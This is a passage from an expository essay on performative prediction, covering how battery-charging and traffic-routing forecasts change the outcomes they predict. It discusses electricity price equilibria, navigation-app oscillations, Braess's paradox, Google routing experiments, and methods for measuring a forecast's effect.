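The day-ahead auction sets the price before any battery charges, so the price can reflect the charging only if somebody predicts it. Hirth assumes retailers predict it. They know customers' batteries will charge when electricity is cheap, so they offer to buy more at low prices. A retailer that ignores the batteries buys too little for the cheap hours and must cover the shortfall at imbalance prices, which apply to deviations from the plan. Even if retailers are slow to learn, traders can spot the regular shortfall and buy in advance, which raises the day-ahead price.

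These are good reasons to predict the charging, but the simulation assumes the prediction is already correct. In the car study, Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate how price-following cars will charge. The mistake costs them little while there are few such cars, but it will cost more as the number grows, so they may well improve. If the number grows faster than they learn, the day-ahead price will stay too low in the cheap hours, and neighbourhoods could get peaks closer to those in the fixed-price simulations.

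Correct predictions may still fail if all the batteries are identical. In equilibrium, the price might be the same at two, three and four in the morning, so owners have no reason to prefer one of these hours. The dishwashers in the earlier example had the same problem, but an auction decided when each one ran. With a posted price, if three o'clock is even slightly cheaper, every battery charges then, and the retailers have bought electricity for the wrong hours. Once the retailers expect charging at three, that becomes the most expensive hour and the batteries switch to another, a cycle that can continue indefinitely.

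Hirth's simulation avoids the flipping because it calculates the equilibrium directly and assumes that households follow it. Real batteries differ in size, and their owners differ in how much solar power they have and when they use electricity, so the combined response should be more gradual. But many homes could run the same software with the same settings, which would make their batteries behave more alike.

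A flexibility contract removes the problem by letting the retailer control the charging in return for giving the customer a discount or free charging. The retailer can then divide the charging between equally cheap hours as planned, without relying on a posted price. Intelligent Octopus Go and Charge Anytime in Britain work this way for cars.

### What field trials found

The only field experiment in Hirth's battery review found a new night peak. Lopez Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 708 installations in low-income households in a randomised trial in Britain. The households' tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. and most expensive from 4 to 7 p.m. After installation, the average household drew the most electricity at 2 a.m., about 40% more than at its previous evening peak.

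The experiment tested something close to the fixed-price case, so its result doesn't contradict Hirth's simulation. The tariff set the cheap hours in advance, and 708 batteries are far too few to affect the British wholesale price. The experiment shows that the peaks in fixed-price simulations can occur in real homes. It also suggests that more batteries wouldn't prevent these peaks if their owners stayed on such tariffs. In simulations that Hirth describes alongside the algebraic model, a tariff with preset cheap periods caused the same peak as fixed prices, even though Hirth had derived the tariff from equilibrium prices.

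The evidence on cars is similar. Hirth's car review lists six studies that used field trials or smart-meter data, and five of them found a new peak. These five include all four tests of tariffs with preset cheap periods, in the Netherlands, Canada, Belgium and Britain. Of the two tests of real-time prices, one in Denmark found a new peak and one in the Netherlands did not. Six studies are too few to rank the tariffs, but a cheap period that starts at the same time every night is likely to make cars start charging together.

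None of these trials can confirm that responsive prices prevent new peaks, because most countries still have too few electric cars to move the price much. To test this, a trial would need to include a large share of the cars or batteries in a whole market. According to Hirth's survey, Ovaere and Vergouwen (2026) found that real-time prices raised the peaks of individual households but had limited effects on the grid as a whole.

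Even modest participation can create a peak. Kamana-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied tariffs with one or two staggered cheap periods for 50 households on a transformer in Auckland, New Zealand. Hirth reports that a second peak formed at the start of the cheap period. It passed the original peak when 20% of the households took part and was 33% higher when all of them did. For 400 households in Massachusetts, Turk and colleagues (2025) found that the new peak passed the old one when 15% of them had electric cars and was 60% higher when 50% did.

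### Which neighbourhoods still get a new peak

A wholesale price covers a whole country or a large region, but a transformer may serve only 100 homes. If batteries are concentrated in a few wealthy suburbs, their charging has little effect on the national price but a large effect on the local transformers. Hirth's simulation of a country where only one neighbourhood has batteries gives the same result as fixed prices.

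Hirth's algebraic model shows how much concentration it takes. The new peak is

B + Xp with fixed prices

B + s√(rE) with responsive prices

B is the power the neighbourhood draws for everything except battery charging in the hour when the batteries charge most. In the first formula, X is the number of batteries and p is the power at which each can charge. In the second, E is the energy that all the country's batteries take in that night, s is the neighbourhood's share of it, and r is the rate, in gigawatts per hour, at which the country's net load falls to its overnight low and then rises again.

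The square root comes from the area of a triangle. On a graph, the country's net load forms a V during the night, and the batteries charge until they have filled the bottom of the V to a level line. The price is then the same in every hour in which they charge, so nobody gains by switching hours. The filled triangle has depth D and width 2D/r, so its area is D²/r. Setting this equal to E gives a depth of √(rE), and the neighbourhood's charging in the lowest hour is its share of that depth.

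Hirth checked the formula for the night of 9 to 10 December 2025, when r was 3.9 gigawatts per hour. The batteries in all 190,000 neighbourhoods hold 76 gigawatt-hours, so the charging load D is about 17 gigawatts, or 91 kilowatts per neighbourhood. Other use adds 68 kilowatts, for a total of 159 kilowatts. The full simulation gave 163 kilowatts, and the old evening peak was 169 kilowatts. On the worst night with fixed prices, 50 batteries charging at 4 kilowatts each add 200 kilowatts to a load of 78 kilowatts. The total is 278 kilowatts, the same as in the simulation.

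The second formula doesn't contain the price curve. A steeper curve makes the night's electricity more expensive, but the batteries still fill the V to the same level, which explains why the simulated peaks barely changed when Hirth varied the curve. The maximum charging power isn't in the formula either, so faster chargers don't raise the peak unless the country has so few batteries that they can all charge at full power around the lowest point. In that case, responsive prices give the same result as fixed ones.

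If the rest of the country has 50 batteries per 100 homes, the model predicts a new peak in a neighbourhood with only about 57. If there were half as many of the same neighbourhoods, and so half as many batteries in the country, charging in each would rise by a factor of √2. On the December night, the load would then be about 197 kilowatts, 17% above the old peak. People in some areas will surely buy batteries sooner than people in others, so local peaks seem likely even if Hirth is right about the average neighbourhood.

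A neighbourhood's weather can also differ from the rest of the country's. On a sunny day, the price is low around noon and batteries charge everywhere. If one neighbourhood is under a cloud, its solar panels can't supply the batteries, so they charge from the grid. Hirth estimates that this would add about 145 kilowatts to the neighbourhood's load, which could rise by only about 110 kilowatts before passing its old peak. The simulations probably understate this problem, because their weather data average out local clouds.

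The formulas can't predict which night will be the worst, and they omit the part of the price that doesn't respond to the batteries. That part can still make all the batteries charge in the same hour, and omitting it understates the peak by about a fifth. Hirth tested the formulas only against the earlier simulations, which rest on most of the same assumptions. The close match confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about how real retailers and households behave.

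Some grid operators want to protect transformers by charging more for network use at busy times. Hirth cites another simulation study in which such charges made the problem worse, because operators set them in advance and they don't rise when many batteries charge at once in the cheap hours. Steiner described a similar effect in 1957. If customers pay for all of a system's capacity through higher prices at the peak, demand in the cheap period can exceed the old peak. Efficient prices would then split the cost of capacity between the two periods.

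### Fleets and charging companies that learn from the response

The owner of a single car can ignore its effect on the price, but the operator of a large fleet can't. Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, treat the fleet operator's decision as a form of performative prediction. The operator chooses how much energy x to request at each charging station. The grid operator then sets a price z that averages μx, so the price data depend on the request. The fleet's cost at each station is

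zx − γx + κx²

where γ is how much the fleet gains from the first unit of energy and κ determines how quickly further units become less useful.

The algorithm adjusts the request slightly after each price, moving toward the performatively stable amount. It does not account for how a smaller request would lower the price. With γ = 1, κ = 2 and μ = 0.5, the stable request is 0.222 units and the best one is 0.2. At the stable request, the operator buys 11% too much, but this reduces its net gain by only about 1%. The loss would be larger if the price responded more strongly.

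Wood and colleagues simulated 10 stations over 100 five-minute steps and repeated the simulation from 1,000 random starting points. Conditions changed at every step, so the algorithm's target changed too. The algorithm's error rose and fell much as the theoretical limit on that error did. The limit was looser when the algorithm relied on one or ten sampled prices than when it knew the average response exactly.

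The simulation used real-time prices from California only as values for μ, the amount by which the price rises for each unit requested. This makes μ vary realistically, but the simulation doesn't show how much a fleet could move Californian prices, because the researchers assumed how prices respond to demand.

When several charging companies compete, each one's demand also depends on its competitors' prices. In *Solving Decision-Dependent Games by Learning from Feedback*, Wood, Zamzam and Dall'Anese (2023) propose that the companies first try a range of random prices and record how demand responds. Each company fits a model of its own demand to these data, and the companies then use the models to calculate equilibrium prices without testing more prices on customers. Repeated retraining, by comparison, can require thousands of rounds and finds only a stable point. However, the method proposed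 in the paper requires rivals to coordinate their price experiments, which they may not want to do.

The researchers tested the calculation with a year of demand data from six charging stations. A company's demand fell when it raised its price and rose when a competitor raised its price. They ran 50 trials of 2,000 steps each and tracked the distance from the equilibrium. Their theory guarantees that the average squared distance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps.

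The trials used real demand data, but Wood and colleagues chose the slopes that describe how demand responds to prices, and added a little random noise to represent errors in learning them. The trials therefore tested the search for an equilibrium, not the learning. The slopes are also implausible for large price changes. Each company loses 1/18 of a unit of demand when it raises its own price by one unit, and gains 1/18 of a unit for each competitor that does so. In the model, if all six companies raised their prices by the same amount, each would sell more electricity, but real drivers could charge at home instead.

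## Travel-time predictions and the traffic they create

Drivers who follow a navigation app are much like car chargers that follow a price. The app predicts how long each route will take, drivers choose a route, and their choices change the travel times that the app measures next. The response is self-defeating, as on the holiday road. But a road has no auction to limit how many cars choose it, so an overreaction continues until the predictions reflect it.

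### Old data on two roads

An app's travel times are always a little out of date. Collecting and processing the data takes time, and a driver who chooses a route at home may reach its busiest stretch 20 minutes later. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied the effect of this delay on two identical roads. The number of cars N on each road changes at the rate

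dN/dt = inflow − N/t(N), where t(N) = (e^N − 1)/N

Here t(N) is the travel time with N cars on the road, measured so that driving an empty road takes 1 unit. The outflow, N/t(N), rises with N at first, then falls as the cars slow each other down. It peaks at about 0.65, when N is about 1.6. If the road gets crowded enough, fewer cars leave than enter, and the road jams.

Most drivers, but not all, take the road that looks faster. The share choosing road 1 is 1/(1 + e^(t₁ − t₂)), where t₁ and t₂ are the roads' travel times τ units of time ago. If road 1 looks one unit slower, 27% of drivers still choose it.

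With current data, a small imbalance between the roads fades as long as the total inflow is below about 1.3, the most the two roads can carry. When the data are old, drivers keep joining the road that used to be faster after it has become the slower one. Once the app shows the change, drivers overreact in the other direction, and traffic swings back and forth. The swings shrink if the delay is short, but above a critical delay they grow until one road jams. Nearly every new driver then takes the other road, which jams too, even though the two roads together have room for everybody.

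Close to the equilibrium, the difference D between the numbers of cars on the two roads follows

D′(t) = −aD(t) − bD(t − τ)

where a measures how much faster the fuller road empties, and b measures how strongly drivers react to the old difference. If a is larger than b, an imbalance fades however old the data are. If b is larger, the imbalance grows once the delay exceeds arccos(−a/b)/√(b² − a²). In one of the simulations, the inflow is 1.1, or 85% of the maximum. This gives a = 0.31 and b = 0.51, so the critical delay is about 5.5 times as long as the drive on an empty road. If the inflow is below about three quarters of the maximum, a is larger than b, and no delay is long enough to make a small imbalance grow.

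For a road that takes ten minutes when empty, the critical delay of 5.5 units means that data are 55 minutes old by the time they matter to the driver, which is a long time for a modern app. If drivers reacted twice as strongly to differences in travel time, the critical delay would drop to about 19 minutes. Drivers who simply take the app's top recommendation react even more strongly than that.

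Krall and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the swings. One was to show drivers travel times based on the average number of cars over some past period. A long average includes both halves of a swing, so the roads look more alike and drivers react less. With a delay of 10 units, averaging over almost any period increased the inflow the roads could handle. With a delay of 5, only long averages helped. With a delay of 1, averaging always made things worse, because the average itself relies on old information.

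The other remedy is to inform fewer drivers. If only a share f of drivers use the app and the rest choose at random, the reaction b shrinks to fb. In the example with an inflow of 1.1, a small imbalance would fade whatever the delay, as long as fewer than about 60% of drivers used the app. However, the example makes this remedy look better than it should because the roads are identical. Drivers who choose at random already split evenly between them, which is ideal, so nobody needs the information.

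A simulated five-by-five grid of streets is a fairer test because its central streets attract more traffic than the outer ones. When the travel-time data were nearly current, the grid could handle more traffic when more drivers had them. With delays of 5 and 15, it could handle the most traffic when only some drivers had the data. At a delay of 15, informing nobody could work better than informing everybody. Withholding travel times from drivers therefore makes sense only if the times are quite old.

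### Swings with live data

Traffic can also swing when the data are live. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, assume that apps always show current travel times and that drivers can change route at every junction. The share of drivers taking a road grows while that road offers a faster way to the destination than the average, and shrinks while it offers a slower one. For two congested highways, the model is

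r′ = r(1 − r)z

z′ = (1 − 2r)λ

where r is the share of drivers taking the first highway, z is how many more cars there are on the second one, and λ is the rate at which cars arrive.

A congested highway in this model lets cars out at its maximum rate, however many are waiting. The fuller highway therefore doesn't empty any faster, which corresponds to a = 0 in the model with old data. The quantity z²/2 − λ ln(r(1 − r)) then stays constant, so the swings can't die out. If 90% of drivers are choosing the first highway when both have the same number of cars, the share later falls to 10%, climbs back to 90%, and keeps swinging while both highways stay congested. The travel times are current, but the share takes time to respond to them, and this lag has much the same effect as old data. In free-flowing traffic, the fuller highway lets out more cars per minute, so the swings shrink.

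Bianchin and Pasqualetti also prove that larger networks with one origin and one destination have a Wardrop equilibrium if they have room for the incoming traffic. In this equilibrium, every route in use takes equally long and no unused route is faster. Traffic that starts close to the equilibrium stays close, but may never settle on it.

The model was consistent with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California on Friday 6 March 2020. This is weak evidence that apps cause such swings, since traffic on a single day can rise and fall for many other reasons.

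One proposed remedy for oscillating traffic is to control how quickly drivers react, which an app could do by changing how often it updates its recommendations. In a simulated network of seven roads, drivers switched routes faster the further travel times rose above their equilibrium values, and didn't switch at all while travel times were at or below those values. Traffic settled under this rule but kept oscillating without it. However, the app would have to know the equilibrium travel times in advance, and these change with demand through the day.

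### Prediction equilibrium

Both these models use current or past travel times, whereas many apps try to predict how traffic will develop during the trip. In a prediction equilibrium, every driver takes the route predicted to be fastest, and the predictions are based on the traffic that these choices create. *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and colleagues, 2021) defines this equilibrium for traffic that changes from minute to minute. Each road in the model has a fixed driving time and a capacity, and cars queue when they arrive faster than the capacity allows. At every junction, drivers use the predicted queues on the roads ahead to choose the route with the earliest predicted arrival.

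Traffic can be in equilibrium even when the predictions are wrong. If an app always predicts empty roads, for example, there is an equilibrium in which everybody takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads, however long the queues become. The equilibrium is a fixed point, in which the predicted travel times come true, only if the predictor is perfect.

Graf and colleagues prove that a prediction equilibrium exists if the predictor meets three conditions:

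- It uses only past and present queues.
- Its predictions change continuously, so a tiny change in the queues never makes a prediction jump.
- It never predicts that a driver could reach the end of a road sooner by entering it later.

In their proof, Graf and colleagues build the equilibrium one short period at a time. Each period is shorter than the driving time on the quickest road, so cars that enter a road during the period can't reach the next junction before it ends, and the arrivals at each junction are already known. They show that these arrivals can always divide among the roads in a way that agrees with the predictions, then repeat the step for the next period.

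An example shows why continuity matters. Suppose 20 cars a minute choose between a short road, which takes 1 minute but lets only 10 cars through per minute, and a long road, which takes 2 minutes and has room for all 20. The app reports the queue on the short road correctly while it contains fewer than 10 cars, but reports 20 cars whenever there are 10 or more. Everybody takes the short road for the first minute, until the queue reaches 10 cars. The app then predicts 3 minutes for the short road, so drivers should take the long one. From then on, no division of the traffic agrees with the predictions. If fewer than 10 cars a minute join the queue, it immediately drops below 10 and the app predicts that the short road is faster again. If 10 or more join, those drivers are taking the road that the app predicts to be slower.

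An app that reported the true queue would avoid this problem. With 10 cars waiting, both roads take 2 minutes, so half the drivers could take each road and the queue would stay at 10. When the app doesn't report the true queue, the jump in its prediction rules out an equilibrium, just as a jump in people's response can rule out a correct forecast.

### Which predictor gets drivers there sooner

Graf and colleagues compared the average travel times of drivers who used five predictors. They ran the comparison on a small invented network with four junctions, a standard model of Sioux Falls with 75 road segments, and a map of central Tokyo with 4,803 segments. The learned predictor was a linear regression that used ten past observations of the queues on a road and its neighbours.

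| Prediction for the queues | Small network | Sioux Falls | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be none | Second | Often the slowest | Fourth |
| They will stay as they are | Behind "none" | Among the fastest | Among the fastest |
| They will keep changing at their current rate | Behind "none" | Among the fastest | Among the fastest |
| They will keep changing at their recent average rate | Behind "none" | Slightly slower | Slowest |
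| Learned from past queues | Fastest | Slightly slower | Among the fastest |

In Tokyo, the learned predictor explained 97% of the variation in queue lengths in the validation data. Yet drivers who used it arrived about as soon as those who assumed the queues would stay as they were. A better prediction helps a driver only if it changes the route they choose, and apparently it seldom did.

In the small network, drivers who ignored the queues did better than those who used any of the three simple queue-based rules. Each predictor guided an equal share of the traffic there, which meant that many drivers were reacting to the same queues at once. The drivers who ignored the queues split evenly between two routes, much like the uninformed drivers in Krall and colleagues' model.

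In the Sioux Falls and Tokyo tests, only a tiny group of drivers used each predictor, while everyone else assumed that queues would stay as they were. The results therefore show only what a few drivers gain from a predictor that has almost no effect on traffic. Graf and colleagues had also trained the learned predictor on simulations in which all drivers assumed that queues would not change. If every driver adopted this predictor, traffic would change and the training data would no longer match it.

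In *Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks*, Gorczyca, Kucharski and colleagues (2026) argue that most machine-learning models of traffic work only while drivers keep choosing routes as they did before, because the models learn how past congestion developed. Their own model takes the planned routes as an input. They trained it on simulations of 1,034 trips in Ingolstadt, Germany, in which the same drivers left at the same times but took different routes. Its error in predicting total travel time was 10.3%, compared with 18% to 82% for earlier models.

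The response function for travel times has two parts. Predictions affect which routes drivers choose, and those routes determine the travel times. The Ingolstadt model covers only the second part, predicting travel times once the routes are known. It would suit the operator of a fleet of self-driving cars, who decides the routes and could test a plan before sending any cars out. An app with human users would also have to predict how many of them will follow its advice.

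### Errors that smooth the response

Real travel-time predictions contain errors, and drivers don't all see the same prediction. *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and Markl, 2024) therefore gives each driver a prediction with its own random error. In equilibrium, the share of drivers who take a road equals the probability that it looks fastest. A small change in the queues then changes only a few drivers' choices, so the split between roads can shift gradually instead of jumping. The paper proves that this equilibrium exists and is unique under mild conditions on the errors. The formula that Krall and colleagues use for drivers' choices is a special case of this model.

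In one example, 3 units of traffic arrive per minute and choose between two routes, each with a bottleneck that lets through 1 unit per minute. If every driver sees the exact current travel times, then in the only equilibrium the split alternates between 1:2 and 2:1 every minute, forever. In a second version, the travel time each driver sees for a route has a random error with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the route's driving time when empty. The split still swings at first, almost reaching 1:2 after one minute, but the swings shrink and it approaches 1:1.

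The errors make the traffic steadier but don't let more of it through. Queues keep growing in both versions because 3 units arrive each minute and the bottlenecks can pass only 2.

Predictions that cover only the present can send drivers in circles, even if they are exact. Graf and colleagues mention an earlier proof that drivers who always follow current travel times can circle forever in a network with only two origin-destination pairs. Each time they approach a junction, the other way looks faster. This can't happen if drivers correctly foresee the whole trip, since a loop only makes it longer.

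### Why accurate predictions can slow everybody down

Even correct predictions for every driver don't guarantee a short average trip. Drivers who each take their own fastest route ignore the delay they cause others, a behavior that economists and computer scientists call selfish routing. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that, as a result, opening a new road can make every trip longer.

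The seven-road network in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's simulations contains an example, although they used it to study oscillation. Suppose 6,000 cars an hour can take either of two routes. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes for every 1,000 cars on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute for every 1,000 cars. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. With 3,000 cars on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

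The city then opens a link from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. It takes 10 minutes plus 1 for every 1,000 cars. The first driver to use it needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes, and an accurate app would recommend it. More drivers follow until 2,000 cars are taking each of the three possible routes:

| Route | Before the link opens | After the link opens |
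|---|---|---|
| Northern | 30 + 53 = 83 | 40 + 52 = 92 |
| Southern | 53 + 30 = 83 | 52 + 40 = 92 |
| Narrow stretches and link | – | 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 |

The app's predictions are now all correct and nobody could save time by switching routes, yet every trip takes 9 minutes longer than before. The first driver to take the link saved 13 minutes but delayed the others by about 27 minutes in total, and total travel time is lowest when nobody uses the link.

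An app that falsely reported the link as closed would get everybody home sooner. So would an app that gave accurate times but recommended the old routes, if people followed its advice. But a driver who checked a rival app would see a trip of 70 minutes instead of 83 and have good reason to take it.

### Simulations of real cities

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021) simulated a December 2020 day in Salt Lake City to estimate how much time apps save on a real street network. The researchers, most of them at Google, modelled 45,000 road segments and between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, all cars took routes that people had driven, according to Google's location data. In a second run, a randomly chosen share of the cars, equal to the share of drivers using Google Maps, took the route that was fastest when they set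 out. The simulation updated its travel times every ten minutes, so these cars affected the advice that later ones received.

Cars that followed the app saved 6.5% of their travel time on average and emitted 1.7% less carbon dioxide. Those whose route changed saved 12.5% of their travel time. These figures cover only cars that followed the app, so they don't measure the effect on other drivers.

The study could understate the savings for users because some drivers in the baseline had probably used an app already and the pandemic had thinned the traffic. But the simulation's errors in trip time, about 17% at 11 a.m. and 25% at 5 p.m., favour the app. The drivers in the baseline had chosen their routes in real traffic, whereas the rerouted cars took the fastest route in the simulation and could benefit wherever it wrongly made a road too fast.

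In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying the share of drivers who used a navigation app from none to all. The app routes came from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. Drivers without an app took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate their imperfect knowledge. The researchers measured how many different roads the cars used and how much carbon dioxide they emitted, which rises when cars crawl or repeatedly stop and start.

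In light traffic, the apps usually reduced emissions, and more so as more drivers used them. In heavy traffic, the result depended on the city:

- In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70–80% of drivers used an app. Beyond that, the benefit shrank.
- In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19–22%. The benefit of Bing Maps and Mapbox peaked at about 12%, with 60–70% of drivers using them.
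- In Rome, the best share ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's low-emission routes, and the average reduction at that point was only 3.3%. With more users, four of the six services raised emissions above the level without any app, Bing Maps by as much as 9.1%.

The apps recommended similar routes to everybody, so traffic concentrated on fewer roads. When all drivers used an app in heavy traffic, cars in Florence and Rome used about 10–14% fewer roads than when none did, and cars in Milan used about 4–7% fewer. Much of the traffic moved to highways and other main roads. These make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differ because the apps sent drivers in Florence to a main road with spare capacity, and drivers in Rome to roads that were already busy.

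A test on an artificial grid supports this explanation. When all cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route, even though those drivers used fewer roads. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions stopped falling when a large share of drivers took the fastest route, because the fastest routes met at the same intersections.

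This simulation leaves out the feedback from traffic to predictions. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for a future date, so the services relied on typical traffic and couldn't respond to jams caused by their own advice. The researchers expect feedback to make the concentration of traffic worse. But it could also reduce it, since an app that detects a jam on the main road starts sending drivers elsewhere. Whether traffic then spreads out or starts to swing back and forth between routes would depend on the delay in the feedback and how strongly drivers react.

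The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Salt Lake City had light traffic for its size that day, and only some of its drivers used the app. The Italian simulations also tend to find a benefit under those conditions. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once traffic returned to normal. Given the Italian results, this seems plausible while a minority of drivers use an app, but much less certain when most do.

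### The ten-city experiment

Google later tested a routing change on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which was published in the journal Nature Cities. In each of ten large US cities, Google's researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments and made Google Maps apply a small penalty to them when it ranked routes. The app then preferred an alternative if it took about as long and used similar kinds of roads.

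Google alternated between the normal rule and the new one from day to day for six months, a method called a switchback design. The new rule changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips. The table shows the median effects for the targeted roads, averaged across the cities where Google reports them.

| Roads | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Targeted segments | About +2% |
| All affected segments | About +0.35% |
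| All affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | About +0.5% |

Fuel consumption rates on the targeted segments fell by 0.5% to 1%. "Affected segments" include the roads that received the diverted cars, so the gain on the congested roads more than made up for any loss elsewhere. In Atlanta, for example, the new rule moved cars from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, and each received only a little extra traffic.

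A driver who spent 30 minutes entirely on affected roads would arrive only about six seconds sooner. But the app achieved this by changing fewer than one trip in fifty, it added almost no time to the diverted drivers' trips, and people who didn't use it benefited too. The result fits the theory of selfish routing. Sending each driver along the fastest route leaves average travel time somewhat higher than it could be, and moving a few drivers to a route that is nearly as fast can save some of that time.

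Applying each rule to a whole city for a day let Google measure the effect on everybody, including drivers without the app. If Google had instead assigned the rules to individual trips at random, drivers under both rules would have shared the same roads on the same day. Less congestion would have helped both groups equally, so comparing them would have missed most of the benefit. Google switched the rule many times in every city, so ordinary differences between days should mostly average out.

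A disadvantage of switching so often is that drivers had little time to adapt. If the new rule were permanent, commuters who don't use the app might notice that the highway had become faster and return to it, filling some of the space the diverted cars had left. The experiment also can't show what would happen if the app diverted 20% of trips instead of 2%, which might congest the alternative roads.

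Google ran the experiment on its own product, chose the cities and roads, and has a commercial interest in showing that its app reduces traffic. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the test without the company's help. But the reported effects are modest, and Google would probably have reported an effect larger than 0.35% if it had wanted to exaggerate.

The experiment tested a change in routing, not the effect of travel-time forecasts. Drivers could see predicted travel times on both kinds of days, and only the ranking of the routes differed. To measure how forecasts affect traffic, Google would have had to hide them from a whole city on some days or deliberately vary the times it showed.

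## Measuring whether a forecast moved the outcome

Past records usually can't show how strongly people respond to a forecast, even if they are complete and the forecasts were always right. Suppose a forecaster calculates a number x from the calendar and the weather, and the delay on the holiday road is 1.8x − 0.8p minutes after a forecast of p minutes. On the day used in the earlier examples, x was 100. The forecaster has found the fixed point and always publishes p = x, so the delay is always x minutes.

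On a second road, drivers ignore forecasts and the delay is x. The two roads produce identical records until the forecaster changes how she forecasts. If she announces 150 minutes on a day when x is 100, the delay drops to 60 minutes on the first road and stays at 100 on the second.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. In their model, the features x affect the outcome directly and also through the prediction that a model computes from them. The quantity an analyst needs is

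M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(P = p)]

which is the average outcome Y for cases with features x if somebody sets the prediction P to p. If the prediction is always the same function of x, the records contain only one value of p for each x. They can't determine M without further assumptions, however many cases they cover.

A model that leaves out the forecast and predicts delays from x alone works only until the forecasting rule changes. If delays respond linearly to the forecast with slope b, the model's mean squared error then grows by b² times the mean squared difference between the old and new forecasts. On the first road, such a model would predict 100 minutes on the day the forecaster announces 150, and would be off by 0.8 × 50 = 40 minutes.

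Adding past forecasts as an input can increase a model's errors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on US census data with simulated responses to the predictions. A model that received both the features and the predictions learned to rely on the predictions alone. When the researchers changed the prediction rule, this model made larger errors than one trained without the predictions.

A change in the data over time doesn't by itself show that a forecast caused it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes shifts that a model causes from those with outside causes, such as an ageing population in a hospital's records. Both can happen at once, and an operator who sees only that the forecasts have become less accurate can't tell which kind of shift is responsible.

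### When past forecasts are enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which an analyst can recover the response from past data. In one, the predictions contain some randomness. If the forecaster adds a random error before publishing, days with the same x get different forecasts, and the analyst can compare them to find the response. In the census simulation, which had 200,000 data points, even small errors were enough. But the comparison covers only the range of the errors, so an analyst can learn little from random changes of up to 10 minutes about what happens if the forecast rises by 50.

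A forecast's effect can also be measured when its predictions come in a few separate categories. Bison Futé grades expected traffic in four colours, so two days with almost the same expected traffic can fall on either side of the line between orange and red. If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a jump in actual traffic there is an effect of the colour. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect only near the line, unless the forecast's inputs and the forecast itself have separate effects that add up. The design would be hard to apply to Bison Futé because few days a year fall close to a line. Authorities may also ban lorries on the worse days, and the jump would then include the effect of the ban.

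An analyst can also separate the two effects if the forecast depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. Suppose the direct effect is a straight line, αx, but the forecast follows a curve, p = ξx + κx². The outcome is αx + bp, so any curvature in the outcome comes from the forecast, and dividing the coefficient on x² by κ gives b. This estimate depends heavily on the direct effect being straight. If the direct effect also contains a curve, δx², the estimate of b is off by δ/κ. With κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, a true b of −0.8 would be estimated as −0.2, and the analyst could not detect the error from the records.

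All three methods assume that the forecasts don't change the features and that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome. They also require a record of every forecast, which standard machine-learning datasets rarely include, according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. Even when these conditions hold, the researchers advise changing a prediction rule in small steps, because the estimated response becomes less accurate as new forecasts move further from past ones.

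### Charging models that learned the wrong response

Prices at charging stations cause the same confusion, because operators raise them when they expect high demand. *A physics-informed and attention-based graph learning approach for regional electric vehicle charging* (Qu, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) covers 18,061 public charging points in Shenzhen, China, over 30 days in the summer of 2022. It groups the points into 247 zones, 57 of which had prices that varied with the time of day. When the researchers raised the price in the inputs to two existing neural networks, both predicted higher demand.

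A network like this can still forecast well while operators keep setting prices in the same way, because a high price indicates a busy period. But an operator who relied on it to relieve a crowded station would cut the price and attract more cars. Before Qu and colleagues corrected their own network, it got the direction of the change in demand right but greatly overestimated the size, predicting changes of up to about 1,000% for price changes within 40%.

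To fix this, they first trained the network on invented examples in which demand falls as the price rises, then gradually mixed in real data. Some examples used an elasticity of −1.48 from a study of public charging in Beijing, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts demand by 1.48%. Others used −0.228, an average for household electricity around the world. The complete model's errors were about 6.57% lower than those of leading existing models. The invented examples alone accounted for an improvement of about 4.18%.

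The corrected network predicted that demand would move by about 75% as much as the price, in the opposite direction. This is much more believable, but the researchers supplied the response themselves rather than measuring it, and 75% lies between the two elasticities they assumed. They also report that the zones around one central zone would pick up over 90% of the demand it lost to a price rise, but the invented examples had assumed that neighbours pick up all of it. Lower forecasting error doesn't confirm these assumptions, because the test data came from the last six days of the same month, presumably with the same pricing habits.

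### Changing the forecast on purpose

Varying the forecast deliberately is more reliable. On the first road, the forecaster could toss a coin each day to decide whether to publish x + 10 or x − 10 minutes. Delays would then average x − 8 minutes after the higher forecast and x + 8 minutes after the lower one, a difference of 16 minutes.

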